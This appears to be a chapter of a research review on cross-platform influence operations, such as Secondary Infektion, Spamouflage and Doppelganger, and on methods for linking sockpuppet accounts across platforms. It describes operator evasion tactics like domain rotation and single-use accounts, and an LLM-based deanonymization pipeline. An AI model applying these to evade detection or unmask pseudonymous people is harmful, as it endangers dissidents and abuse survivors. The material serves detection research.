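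Parallel personas take a lot of work because the operator has to win an audience separately on each platform. The Reddit accounts averaged only about 15 posts each, so most of them can't have built much of a following. Some operators save work by using one persona in several places. Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) describes 4,789 Facebook accounts, run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and posted the same content on different platforms. Some had the same name and profile picture on Facebook and X, so anyone able to search both sites could match them. The Internet Research Agency also reused some names, but not always in the same role. For example, 99% of the material one account published on Twitter was original, compared with 16% for the Reddit account with the same name.

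### Single-use accounts: Secondary Infektion

A Russian operation known as Secondary Infektion spread its posts far more thinly. In *Exposing Secondary Infektion*, Nimmo, Francois and colleagues (2020) traced at least 2,500 items that it posted in seven languages between January 2014 and early 2020. The items appeared on more than 300 platforms and forums, including Facebook, Reddit, a forum about the Pakistani civil service and another for the English town of Dover. That averages about eight items per site over six years. Reddit and Medium, a blogging platform, had many more, so most of the small forums can have had only a few.

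The operators typically forged a document, wrote an article about the supposed leak and published it from a new account. On 4 June 2018 they posted an article on Medium that accused Britain of pressing Swedish scientists to blame Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal. The same article appeared that day on five other sites under variants of the name "Peterblom". A Spanish translation appeared on two sites the next day, and a Ukrainian one on three more later that month. Graphika's *The Techniques* traces all these posts to a single forgery.

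In its early years the operation also had lasting personas, which republished articles that single-use accounts had already posted, according to Graphika's *Early Experiments with Personas*. From mid-2016 it relied almost entirely on single-use accounts. One account on a German site was last active seven minutes after it was registered. Nimmo (2019), in *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion*, found that another, on Reddit, posted its only comment 70 seconds after it was created.

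Most of the methods in the previous sections don't work on such accounts. A co-action network would leave out nearly all of them for inactivity, and a behavioural classifier needs a sequence of actions, which they lack. Even when a platform catches one, the account has no friends, past posts or repeated partners that could lead to the next. Facebook exposed a small group of the operation's accounts in May 2019, but the operators had far more on sites such as Medium and Reddit, according to *Operation Secondary Infektion* (2019), a study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab.

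The operators left other evidence because they followed a routine:

- They opened accounts on several sites on the same day under similar names. "Tom Taylor" joined an Austrian local news site on 1 March 2019, "TomTay" joined a German forum that day, and each posted once.
- They returned to the same set of websites often enough for Graphika to recognise the pattern.
- In every language except Russian, they made mistakes that a native speaker wouldn't. One forged letter misspelled the name of its supposed author, the head of Sweden's defence research agency.

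Because the accounts were new, a very simple filter could also catch them. In September 2017 Reddit's r/spain forum automatically removed one of the operation's posts because the account was 21 minutes old. The same account posted its article five times in less than an hour and received three upvotes in total.

That result was typical. Nimmo and colleagues point out that the operators "effectively reset their following to zero" with each new account. The one big exception came in October 2019, when the operation posted documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States that became a major story in the British general election. Unlike the operation's usual material, these documents appear to have been genuine, and their contents attracted attention that the accounts could not.

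The operation ran for more than five years before Facebook exposed it, possibly because it was spread over so many sites. Nimmo and colleagues suggest that the range of sites may have been a security measure, since no one platform could do the operation much harm. But much of the delay could also be because the posts were so obscure that few people had a reason to investigate them, or because far fewer researchers were looking for such operations before 2016.

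Exposure hurt the operation. After May 2019, the number of posts and platforms fell sharply for a time, and the operators nearly stopped posting in English. Recorded Future (2021), a security company, found that their methods had hardly changed and still weren't working, partly because platforms suspended the accounts and forum moderators intervened.

### Planting on small sites: Spamouflage

Spamouflage started on the largest platforms and spread outwards. The operation worked mainly on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube when Graphika named it in 2019. By August 2023, Meta had linked it to more than 50 platforms and forums, including Nigerian, Indonesian and Australian ones. Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 groups and 15 Instagram accounts (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023, *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report*). By then, much of the operation's Facebook activity consisted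 of links to articles it had already planted elsewhere.

One campaign tried to persuade people that COVID-19 had come from the United States. The operators apparently wrote a 66-page "research paper" and uploaded it to Zenodo, a site where scientists share their work. They promoted it in two videos on YouTube and Vimeo. They then published an article on LiveJournal, Tumblr, Medium and other sites, citing the paper and embedding the videos. Finally, accounts on Facebook, X, Reddit and elsewhere shared links to the article.

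Facebook could see only this last step on its own service. The accounts that had uploaded the paper and published the article were on other companies' platforms, and suspending the Facebook accounts that shared the link did not take the article down. Meta's investigation began with public reports about activity on other sites against a human rights organisation in late 2022, a lead that Facebook's own data would not have provided.

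To supply so many sites, the operators reused the same text. Hundreds of accounts on different services posted identical comments about their supposedly personal experiences. Some comments included what looked like a serial number, as if pasted from a numbered list. Outside researchers could search for the exact wording of odd headlines, such as "Rummors and truth of COVID-19". The accounts also posted in shifts, with bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, Beijing time, and breaks for lunch and supper. Groups of accounts hundreds of miles apart used the same proxy servers, a link visible to Meta but not to the public.

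Spamouflage was less careful than Secondary Infektion. Its operators typically posted the same article five to ten times from one account over a few days. One article could therefore appear hundreds of times across all the platforms, and removing it completely would have required many companies to act. Nimmo and colleagues at Meta acknowledge that this resilience may have been accidental, because the operators may have had a quota to fill.

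They also believe that Facebook's automated removals pushed the operation towards smaller sites. The order of events fits, though that explanation also makes Meta look good. The operation gained few readers on the smaller sites, and many of the comments that Meta saw on the operation's posts came from its own accounts.

The operators lacked an audience and tried to buy one. About 560,000 accounts followed the removed Pages, but most were probably fake and came from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, whereas the Pages posted mainly in Chinese and English. One Page had advertised lingerie in Chinese before abruptly switching to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan. The purchase gave the operators a large follower count, but the Page's history made them look more suspicious.

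In 2024 ISD researchers found some Spamouflage accounts on X that posed as supporters of Donald Trump and did get responses from real Americans. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones reposted one of them. The operators had put more effort into tailoring a few personas to their audience, which seems to have brought more attention than posting on another dozen forums. The operation was still using American personas in 2026.

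### Returning after a suspension, or arriving somewhere new

Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, in July 2023. *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (Rosen, 2023) reports that accounts linked to an influence operation Meta had previously removed tried to establish themselves there within 24 hours, and that Meta detected and blocked them. Rosen, then Meta's chief information security officer, explains that Threads used the enforcement systems developed for Instagram and the company's other apps, so Meta did not have to learn about old adversaries from scratch.

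This was an unusually favourable case for the defender. If the accounts had gone to another company's new app, that company would not have had Meta's records of devices, logins and past associates. It might have had a list of names and domains from Meta, but an operator can change those. Rosen does not name the operation or say how many accounts there were, so the episode shows that operators may try a new platform very quickly, but not how often they succeed.

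Records of past takedowns can remain useful for years. In 2023 Meta removed 22 Facebook accounts, 21 Pages and seven Instagram accounts, run from Türkiye and Iran, and found links to a network that it had taken down in 2018. The operators had also tried to post links to their supposedly independent news sites on Twitter, Telegram, LinkedIn and Pinterest. Those companies could have seen the links, but they could not have seen the connection to the 2018 network unless Meta told them.

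Operators also join new platforms without being forced off old ones. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign also known as Matryoshka, sends fake material to journalists and fact-checkers while spreading it on social media. For the period from September 2024 onwards, CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts more than 700 emails and nearly 600 separate fakes, which impersonated over 180 people and institutions. The operators distributed the material mainly through Telegram, hired networks to amplify it on X, created fake media personas on Bluesky and later added TikTok.

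Bluesky had acted against most of the accounts involved, while X had done much less. The operation therefore seems to have spread to Bluesky more to reach another audience than to escape X. Even a prompt response by Bluesky left the rest of the operation running, including its centre on Telegram.

In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) examined the Bluesky accounts in January and February 2025. The operators had stolen the identities of moderately well-known people, including political candidates and university employees, who used X but had not yet joined Bluesky. The accounts then promoted right-wing German politics as the federal election approached.

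The people being impersonated had no accounts on Bluesky, so users there had no genuine profile to compare with each fake. A short account history wasn't suspicious, because many real users had only just arrived. The stolen identity gave the operator some of the credibility that a new account normally lacks, but the real person could expose the fake. Someone who compared the two platforms could find the original profile on X and ask its owner.

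The emails may have been another way to make up for a small audience. A news story about a single fake can reach far more people than the operator's accounts would. CheckFirst therefore urges journalists to avoid amplifying isolated examples and, when they do report on one, to describe the campaign behind it.

### Changing web domains: Doppelganger

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency, began running websites that imitated European newspapers. Fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, X and other services posted links to these sites. Meta first disrupted the operation, known as Doppelganger, in September 2022 and named the companies that December.

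The operators responded mainly by changing the addresses that people saw. From June to mid-September 2022, their accounts usually linked directly to the imitation sites. After Meta blocked these, the accounts linked to backup domains that redirected readers to the imitations, often through several intermediate addresses. Some backup names were increasingly misspelled, such as "t-onlinr" and then "t-onlinl" for the German news portal t-online. In late October the operators switched to addresses hosted under another company's domain. By the end of 2022 they were using unrelated domains, probably hijacked, whose names referred to subjects such as power washers and book clubs.

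Promoting one article through many web addresses weakens any method that looks for accounts sharing the same link. If ten accounts promote a fake article through ten different addresses, a co-action network built from those addresses does not connect the accounts, although every reader reaches the same article. A list of known bad sites also becomes out of date as soon as the operator registers a new one.

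The destination remains useful evidence because the operators can't replace an elaborate imitation site as easily as a redirect. Their mistakes are also useful evidence. The French and Ukrainian versions of a fake NATO site had English menus copied from NATO's English pages. One account replied to a news story about a rescue at sea with a comment on American politics and the war in Ukraine. Many of the operation's Facebook Pages had names made from two adjectives, such as "Frizzy Impeccable".

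By August 2023 Meta had blocked over 2,000 of the domains and tens of thousands of attempts to run fake accounts and Pages. Many of the websites were still online, because a block on Facebook does not affect a site's host or its links on other platforms. The operation had also expanded from Germany, France and Ukraine to the United States and Israel. Three years later, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) devoted a chapter to how the operation was changing.

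Domain rotation helped Doppelganger keep links in circulation, but Meta found no sign that real people were amplifying the operation's accounts or Pages. The operators seemed to have given up on building an audience on Meta's platforms and focused on replacing what they lost. This makes more sense for a contractor than for someone who needs to persuade voters. Nimmo and colleagues note that a company can profit from an ineffective campaign while its client keeps paying, and that it has a reason to exaggerate its success. The operation's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it influenced anyone.

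### Does dispersal have to cost an operator its audience?

Secondary Infektion and Doppelganger spread across many platforms and reached very few people, but their material was also clumsy. The same was true of Spamouflage until some of its operators put more work into their personas. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the operations' limited reach came from using many platforms and how much from poor execution.

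Meta removed another network in 2023, whose operators it linked to four Turkish social media agencies. The operators created fictitious brands with their own logos, visual styles and hashtags, and used them on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and TikTok. About 1.3 million accounts followed one or more of the network's Facebook Pages. This figure does not measure how many people the operators persuaded, because they had spent roughly $667,000 on Facebook advertising and follower counts can include fake accounts. Still, the audience was much larger than single-use accounts could build, which suggests that the number of platforms is not the main problem.

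The operators kept the brands but changed the fake accounts that managed the Pages, which Meta thinks was probably an attempt to avoid detection. A Page could then keep its followers even if it lost one of those accounts, but the brands made the operation recognisable on every platform. Journalists or researchers had already reported on part of the activity, and Meta used their work in its investigation.

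The operator's choice is largely between keeping an identity and discarding it. A lasting persona or brand can gain followers, but it accumulates posts, contacts and habits that investigators can examine. A single-use account leaves investigators little to examine, but it starts with no followers. The operator can buy followers, pay for advertising, steal a reputation or try to get journalists to spread the story, but each of these leaves its own evidence.

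There is only limited evidence that spreading over many platforms prolongs an operation. Secondary Infektion, Spamouflage and Doppelganger all continued after exposure, but this may be because their operators kept replacing lost accounts. The Scottish personas from the first section survived for more than two years on a single large platform, X. No study in this literature compares dispersed operations with otherwise similar ones that did not disperse. Researchers can also count only the dispersed operations that investigators eventually connected, so there may be others with large audiences that nobody has found.

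### When real users move

Ordinary people also change platforms, often in groups. Suppose a platform bans a forum and 500 of its members join another site over the same weekend. Many keep their old usernames, follow one another and post the same links about the ban. A detector on the new site would pick up hundreds of new accounts acting alike, much as it would if one operator had created them all. The members are coordinated and may be breaking the new site's rules, but their accounts are not sockpuppets if each person runs their own.

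A fall in activity on one platform doesn't show where its users went. Rosen describes a study in which Meta researchers examined six occasions when Facebook removed the networks of banned hate organisations. The people closest to each organisation's core audience showed some backlash at first, then engaged less with the network and with hateful content. This is encouraging evidence about Facebook, but a similar decline could occur there if some of the audience had moved to another site. Researchers would need data from both sites to find out.

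The false identities on Bluesky show how closely an operator's move to a new platform can resemble a real person's. A lecturer who leaves X for Bluesky would naturally keep the same name, photograph and biography, and would start with no posts. An impostor's profile would look the same. A link from the lecturer's old X account or university page could confirm that the new profile is genuine, but many real people never add one, so its absence proves little.

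Reusing a username is also weak evidence of an operation, since genuine users often do it so that friends can find them. Reposting old material after a move is normal too, particularly for people who make videos or music. It is much harder to find an innocent explanation for hundreds of supposedly different people telling the same personal story in the same words, as Spamouflage's accounts did, or for someone joining several forums in one day, posting the same forged letter on each and never returning.

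## Linking accounts across platforms, 2020 to 2026

An investigator who finds the same forged letter on Reddit and on a local news forum still has to work out whether one operator posted both copies. Accounts on different platforms can't befriend or repost one another, so investigators need other evidence to connect them, such as links to the same website, similar names, a shared writing style or matching active hours.

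### Following links by hand

Starbird and Wilson (2020), in *Cross-Platform Disinformation Campaigns*, traced the campaign against the White Helmets, the Syrian rescue organisation, from Twitter to YouTube. They collected 913,028 English-language tweets about the organisation from May 2017 to June 2018 and grouped the accounts that retweeted one another, finding one large group that supported the White Helmets and another that attacked them. The researchers then looked up every YouTube video the tweets linked to, 1,747 in all, although 260 had already disappeared.

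The critics posted 43,340 tweets linking to 1,604 YouTube videos, while the supporters, who mostly uploaded short clips directly to Twitter, posted 2,225 tweets linking to 254. One journalist among the critics linked to 49 videos, 33 of them on her own YouTube channel. Starbird and Wilson traced some footage on that channel to the Russian state broadcaster RT, which also interviewed her and published her articles.

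This showed how the material travelled and who amplified it, but not that anyone had hidden a connection. The journalist used her own name on both platforms. Many of the other accounts seemed to belong to sincere activists, although there was some evidence that political organisations ran a few others as fake personas.

The researchers could also see only videos that someone had shared on Twitter. A follow-up paper, *Cross-platform Information Operations* (Wilson and Starbird, 2021), described how campaigners used smaller platforms as a safeguard against what they saw as censorship by the large ones. A search that starts on a large platform will miss any content that stays on the smaller ones.

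### Shared links on three platforms

Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, automated the search for shared links. They collected posts about the US presidential election from May and June 2024: 6.0 million from X, 4.3 million from public Telegram chats and 46,310 from Facebook pages and groups. Their method extends the co-action network to several platforms:

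1. Leave out accounts that shared fewer than ten different links, and expand shortened web addresses so that copies of a link match.
2. Leave out links that appeared fewer than five times, along with the most popular ones.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts, giving rare links more weight. Some networks compare accounts within one platform, and others compare only accounts on different platforms.
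4. Remove weak connections and peripheral accounts together, using the density of the remaining groups to decide how many to remove.

Earlier methods removed either weak connections or accounts with low eigenvector centrality. Cinus and colleagues tried many combinations of both thresholds and calculated the density of every group that was still connected:

density = connections present ÷ connections possible

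A group's density is the share of its possible pairs that are connected. Five accounts can form ten pairs, so nine connections give a density of 0.9. Accounts that work together should nearly all resemble one another, whereas accounts linked by a chain of chance resemblances form a sparse group. The researchers therefore tracked the density of the least dense group and chose thresholds at which it jumped. On Telegram, keeping only the top 1% of connections and the top 1% of accounts raised this density from 0.18 to 0.87. They judged the jumps by eye, so another team might choose different thresholds.

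The researchers also searched each platform separately for accounts that posted nearly identical text within a day of each other. They did not compare text across platforms, because Telegram messages and X posts differ too much in length and style.

| Platform | Accounts, pages or channels | Flagged for similar text | Flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 15,537 | 57 | 233 |
| X | 178,379 | 221 | 764 |
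| Facebook | 6,137 | 16 | 25 |

Searching by copied text found almost entirely different accounts from searching by links. The overlap was 1.3% on Telegram, 0.5% on X and zero on Facebook. An investigator who searched only by links would have missed nearly all the accounts that copied text.

Comparing links within a single platform flagged only 33 Telegram channels and 19 X accounts. Adding the text matches brings the counts to at most 90 channels and 240 accounts, so most of the totals must have come from comparing links across platforms. That cross-platform comparison is the least tested part of the method, because the researchers had no labelled accounts to test it on. On the benchmark of 26 Twitter operations, precision was above 90% and recall was about 10%.

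The Facebook results show that a search for coordination can find accounts that aren't deceiving anyone. All 16 accounts flagged for similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network that publishes under its own brand. The pages flagged for shared links promoted a conservative news site and an activist who signs his posts. Both sets of accounts were coordinated, but Cinus and colleagues go beyond the evidence in calling them inauthentic.

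The Telegram results are more suspicious. About 1% of the channels posted nearly half of all the links to Russian state-affiliated outlets, and none of these channels was connected to a media organisation. Cinus and colleagues suggest possible Russian interference. However, many of the flagged channels promoted conspiracy theories, and the shared links aren't enough to tell whether their owners were following instructions or simply liked the Russian videos.

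### From X accounts to cloned websites

The evidence of deception was better for a smaller network on X. Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, searched 17.8 million tweets about the same election for accounts that shared the same links, and kept only the most central. They found 34 accounts and later added six that shared very similar links. Fifteen had the same sentence in their biographies, including the misspelling "clik".

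The accounts promoted six mock news sites, four of which were copies of one another under different names. The copies carried the logo of a YouTube channel that some of the X accounts advertised in their biographies. If each account had promoted a different copy, a search for shared links would have missed the connection, but the copied sites and shared logo would still have revealed it.

By 25 October 2024, X had suspended about a quarter of the accounts, and the six sites had gone offline. More than 500 accounts had shared the sites by 1 July, which Minici and colleagues take as a sign that the campaign was gaining momentum. Some of those accounts probably belonged to real supporters. But a method that keeps only the most central accounts will miss other members of the network, and some of these may be among the 500. The researchers do not name an operator.

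### Recognising a working routine

Shared links are no help when an operator promotes different material on each platform, as the Internet Research Agency did with its jokes on Reddit. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether the routine of the agency's staff would still connect the accounts. They call this routine a production signature, and measure it only from the time of each action and whether it was a post, a reply or a repost. An account's profile has four parts:

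- **Daily rhythm:** the share of activity in each hour of the day.
- **Regularity:** activity on weekdays compared with weekends, and how much of it falls in the six busiest hours.
- **Pace:** the gaps between actions.
- **Action mix:** the shares of posts, replies and reposts.

The researchers trained classifiers on the agency's Twitter accounts and ordinary Twitter users, using no Reddit labels. They then applied the classifiers to 96 of the agency's Reddit accounts and to ordinary Reddit users who had posted similar amounts. The main models reached an AUC between 0.90 and 0.94.

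| Information used | AUC on Reddit after training on Twitter |
|---|---|
| Action mix alone | 0.95 |
| Full profile | 0.94 |
| Daily rhythm alone | 0.92 |
| Daily rhythm and regularity | 0.91 |
| Meaning of the posts | 0.81 |
| Regularity alone | 0.79 |
| Pace alone | 0.72 |

The full profile scored only 0.05 less than it did after training on Reddit, while the detector that compares the meaning of posts lost 0.17. This comparison slightly overstates how well timing works, because each figure for the signature comes from the better of two classifiers, and an investigator without Reddit labels wouldn't know which to choose. With the other classifier, daily rhythm alone scored 0.85, and the advantage of rhythm and regularity over content was too small to be certain.

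#### Why hours carried over and volume did not

The agency's Moscow office hours stood out on both platforms because ordinary users spread their activity more widely over the day. The staff seem to have kept these hours regardless of their audience. On Twitter, the daily activity patterns of the English-language and Russian-language accounts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A set of 28 accounts that used Black Lives Matter hashtags were active at times closer to those of ordinary Twitter users, but the difference could be due to chance.

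Action mix scored highest because the agency's Reddit accounts mostly started threads, while the ordinary users in the comparison mostly commented. Any classifier that associated original posts with an operation would have done well. That difference may not exist elsewhere, and a classifier trained on Chinese accounts, which had learned the opposite association, scored 0.06.

The agency's accounts averaged about 2,500 actions each on Twitter and 110 on Reddit, while the ordinary accounts averaged about 120 on Twitter and 6,200 on Reddit. High posting volume therefore suggested an agency account on Twitter but an ordinary one on Reddit, partly because Tian and Rizoiu compared the agency's accounts with very active Reddit users. Posting pace was not a reliable signal across platforms either. When they rescaled the gaps between actions to suit each platform's usual pace, the ranking on Reddit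 was no better than chance.

A high AUC still leaves many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts, one classifier catches 68% of the agency's accounts using the full profile, and the other catches 43%. If 1 account in 100 belonged to the agency, only about 12% of the flagged accounts would be the agency's, even with the better classifier. The ordinary users flagged by mistake were active mainly on weekdays, perhaps because they posted from work.

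A threshold chosen on Reddit doesn't work on Twitter, where it flags 99% of ordinary accounts. To set a threshold on a new platform, investigators would need a good sample of ordinary users there, but they wouldn't need examples of the operation.

#### Why the signature does not identify one operation

A classifier trained on an Iranian operation whose working hours overlapped with the Russian agency's ranked the agency's Reddit accounts with an AUC of up to 0.88. This was nearly as high as the 0.91 from a classifier trained on the agency itself.

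Tian and Rizoiu also tried a more detailed model of each operation's behaviour. It combines every action with one of ten ranges for the gap before it, which gives 30 possible steps, and learns to predict an account's next step from the previous ones. A second model does the same for ordinary users. An account's score is:

score = average, over its steps, of ln(probability under the operation's model ÷ probability under the ordinary users' model)

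If the operation's model gives a step a probability of 0.3 and the ordinary users' model gives it 0.1, the step contributes ln(0.3/0.1), or about 1.10, to the average. On Twitter, every operation's model ranked the accounts of other operations above ordinary users, with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC was only 0.24 to 0.80 when the researchers used the models to rank an operation's own accounts above those of other operations. On Reddit, the Iranian model ranked the Russian accounts better than the Russian model did, with an AUC of 0.85, against 0.63.

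The models seem to recognise organised posting in general. However, classifiers trained on labelled accounts from two operations could tell them apart by their posting hours, with an AUC of at least 0.91 for every pair. This could help an investigator choose between two known suspects, but it can't identify an operator missing from the training data. The differences in hours may also come from the roles the accounts played or the years they were active.

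Posting routines also change over time. Up to 2017, accounts in the Chinese data made 55% of their posts in their six busiest hours; in 2019, they made 99% of them in those hours. New accounts explain only part of this change, because accounts active throughout also changed their routines. A signature can therefore become outdated even if nobody is trying to evade detection. Tian and Rizoiu have not yet tested how well their method works when accounts deliberately change their timing.

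#### Telegram channels that post together

Two channels can keep the same hours without ever acting together. On Telegram, Tian and Rizoiu could examine this separately, because a forwarded message names its source. They studied 938 public channels, grouped those that had forwarded messages from at least three of the same sources, and then checked whether the channels in a group published original posts at the same times. Their measure is:

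*S* = variance of the group's posts per ten minutes ÷ average variance after shifting each channel by a random number of whole weeks

The variance of the group's total is higher when channels post together than when they post independently, because independent channels' bursts often coincide with others' silences. Shifting the channels by whole weeks preserves each channel's usual posting hours but breaks any connection between channels. An *S* of 1 therefore means that weekly habits explain the pattern.

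A group of 23 channels associated with Iranian news outlets had an *S* of 1.48, compared with about 1.11 for political channels with similar volumes. The detector that judges accounts one at a time did not pick out this group, flagging 43.5% of its channels but 67% of channels with Telegram's verification badge. The rate for verified channels was probably higher because many belong to organisations with regular hours.

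News could explain much of the synchrony. After Iran's missile attack on 13 April 2024, the 23 channels posted at 13.5 times their normal rate, and shifting their posts by whole weeks does not account for such events. With one-minute intervals instead of ten-minute ones, their *S* fell to 1.10. The channels seldom posted at the same moment but did post within a few minutes of one another, as newsrooms following the same story would.

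To test whether channels posted in step because of the news or because they had coordinated, the researchers compared each group's members with similar channels outside it. In two groups that covered the Yemen conflict and Iranian news agencies, channels posted in step with outsiders almost as often as with each other. In a group advertising cryptocurrency and another exchanging promotions, members posted in step mostly with each other. The advertisers are therefore more likely to have coordinated than the political channels, although the timing is not evidence that they deceived anyone.

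### Names and profiles

Some operators keep a persona's name when they move it to another platform. The Internet Research Agency's persona BlackToLive promoted blacktolive.org on four Reddit forums and, four days later, on Twitter, according to Quartz's *How to avoid an election 2020 misinformation nightmare*. Promoting the same obscure website links the accounts more strongly than the handle alone, which two strangers might both choose.

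In *Identifying cross-platform user relationships in 2020 U.S. election fraud and protest discussions*, Murdock, Carley and Yağan (2023) tested five rules for pairing accounts across platforms, using 24 million posts from Twitter, Facebook, Reddit and Instagram.

| Rule for pairing accounts on two platforms | Pairs found |
|---|---|
| One account repeatedly linked to the other's posts | 7,656 |
| Names differed by at most one character, and both posted the same link | 2,816 |
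| Both were repeatedly the first on their platforms to post the same links | 1,807 |
| As above, but each was ahead of the other more than once | 225 |
| Both repeatedly posted the same link and hashtag or key phrase within five minutes | 59 |

Among the 225 pairs that took turns to post first, 63% also had matching names, which suggests that many of the pairs had a single owner. Names were much less useful on Reddit, where people usually stay anonymous. Only 3% of the matching-name pairs included a Reddit account.

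Murdock and colleagues checked three of the rules by randomly reassigning the posts' authors 1,000 times. The rules had produced 1,807, 225 and 59 pairs from the real data, and the most they produced in any random reassignment was 160, 8 and 14, respectively. Chance can't explain most of the real pairs, but openly shared ownership can. One pair was the Facebook and Twitter accounts of a Tulsa television station, which posted its articles on both. An investigator using these rules would have to rule out many such newsroom accounts to find a sockpuppet.

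#### Academics who moved to Bluesky

Accounts are harder to match when their handles differ between platforms. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, searched 16.7 million Bluesky accounts for 276,431 academics who had used X. Only 53% of the academics they matched had the same handle on both platforms, so a search for identical handles would have missed nearly half of them.

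Checking every possible pair would have taken about five trillion comparisons, so the researchers shortlisted up to ten Bluesky candidates with similar display names, ten with similar handles and ten whose names and biographies had similar meanings. A small language model, trained on pairs that people had checked by hand, then classified each candidate as the same person or not.

The shortlists contained 87% of the true matches, and the model identified 93% of the matches in its test. Together, the two steps would find about 81% of true matches if their errors are independent. The model's precision was 97% in a test where a third of the pairs were true matches. Precision could be lower in the full search, because most academics had no Bluesky account and all the candidates for them were wrong.

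Academics are also unusually easy to match because they want colleagues to recognise them. But a matching profile doesn't prove that the same person owns both accounts. When Operation Overload copied real people's X profiles on Bluesky, a profile-matching program could have linked the fake accounts to the people they impersonated.

Even a shared handle may be weak evidence that the same person runs both accounts. Tian and Rizoiu had enough data to compare six pairs of Internet Research Agency accounts with identical handles on Twitter and Reddit. The routines of the paired accounts were no more alike than those of randomly paired accounts. Different employees may have run the same persona on different platforms, but six pairs are too few to settle the matter.

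### Linking people by what they write

Traditional comparisons of writing style try to ignore the topic and concentrate on habits such as sentence structure. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, did the opposite, using language models to compare what people had revealed about their work, homes and interests. The method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each account's posts as a set of personal details.
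2. The program represents each summary as a list of numbers and finds the most similar candidates.
3. A language model reads the shortlist and chooses a match or declines to answer.
4. The program ranks the chosen matches by confidence and discards those below a threshold.

The main test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then searched for them among about 89,000. At 99% precision, the method found 45% of the owners. Without the third step it found 4%, and an older method that compared attributes such as cities and employers found 0.1%. At 90% precision, the full method found 54%.

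The results depended heavily on how much people revealed. In another test, the team split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets, as if each user had two accounts, and compared only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for users who mentioned one film in both sets and 48% for those who mentioned ten or more. Newer models will probably do better. Just letting the same model reason for longer raised recall in the LinkedIn test from 36% to 45% at 99% precision.

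#### Error rates when matches are rare

In most of these tests, every account had a match, but most accounts in a search for sockpuppets have none, and each of those could be falsely accused. Lermen and colleagues estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method would still find at least 9% of the possible matches at 90% precision.

The researchers' data can't establish 90% precision, because they tested only 5,000 accounts that have no partner. To achieve that precision, the method could wrongly match only about one in a million such accounts. A single wrong match among the 5,000 would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%.

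The researchers also did not test the method on known sockpuppets. An honest person usually has the same job, city and hobbies on every site, but an operator can invent a different life for each persona. The Scottish network's supposed nurse and its Liverpool supporter might share no personal details, even if the same employee wrote for both. The method is therefore probably a greater threat to honest people with pseudonyms than to a careful operator.

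#### The cost to legitimate anonymity

Lermen and colleagues also gave AI agents access to web search and asked them to name people from descriptions of their posts. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users and named the wrong person 25 times. Each search cost between $1 and $4. The agents also worked from partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, and appear to have identified nine correctly and two wrongly.

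At that price, a government could try to unmask thousands of dissidents, and a stalker could easily afford to search for one victim. Whistleblowers and abuse survivors also depend on pseudonyms. Even at 99% precision, a search that named 10,000 people would misidentify 100, and someone wrongly identified as a dissident might have no way to prove the mistake.

The researchers withheld their code and data. They suggest that platforms limit bulk access to users' posts and that AI companies watch for misuse. However, they doubt that such monitoring would work, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Limiting bulk access would also make it harder for outsiders to investigate information operations. Those investigators can avoid some of the harm by asking only whether two accounts have the same operator, which seldom requires a private person's name.

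### Which links survive

An operator can change what the accounts post, who they pretend to be or when they are active. Each change breaks different links:

| Link between accounts | New content | New personas | New schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same web links | Breaks if the accounts promote different sites | Survives | Survives if the method ignores timing |
| Same handle or biography | Survives | Breaks | Survives |
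| Personal details in posts | Weakens | Breaks if the new personas have different lives | Survives |
| Same working hours | Survives | Survives | Breaks |
| Posting within the same few minutes | Survives | Survives | Survives if all the accounts move together |

In the table, only the evidence on working hours comes from a test on a known operation's accounts on two platforms. The agency used different content and personas on Twitter and Reddit, but its working hours were still distinctive. The rest of the table is inferred from how the methods work, and none of these studies measured how quickly each link weakens.

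Similar hours of activity are the most durable link between accounts, but one of the least specific. A cloned website or the same misspelled sentence in several biographies is easy for an operator to replace, but much harder to explain as a coincidence. Investigators therefore need a more specific link like these before concluding that accounts with similar hours share an operator.

The software used to publish posts may also link accounts. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* connected Twitter accounts through the apps they shared. This method could link accounts across two platforms only if the operator used the same tool on both and each company disclosed which tool published the posts.

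## Language models in the hands of operators and investigators, 2023 to 2026

Spamouflage's operators posted the same personal story, word for word, from hundreds of accounts posing as different people. A language model can write a different story for each account at very little cost. It can also correct a foreign speaker's grammar and keep a persona's job, opinions and tone consistent through months of conversation. Copied wording, language mistakes and thin profiles have therefore become less reliable signs of an operation.

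An operator who rewrites every post still has to choose whom to attack and which sites to promote, and has to publish while people are paying attention. The accounts still need software, servers and internet connections, which operators often set up for all of them at once. These choices and shared systems can leave evidence of coordination even when every post is unique, though investigators may need more of it.

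### The fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, describe an early network of 1,140 Twitter bots that apparently used ChatGPT to write posts and replies. ChatGPT refused some of the operator's requests with a stock reply containing the phrase "as an AI language model". The network came to light because the operator carelessly let the bots tweet these refusals.

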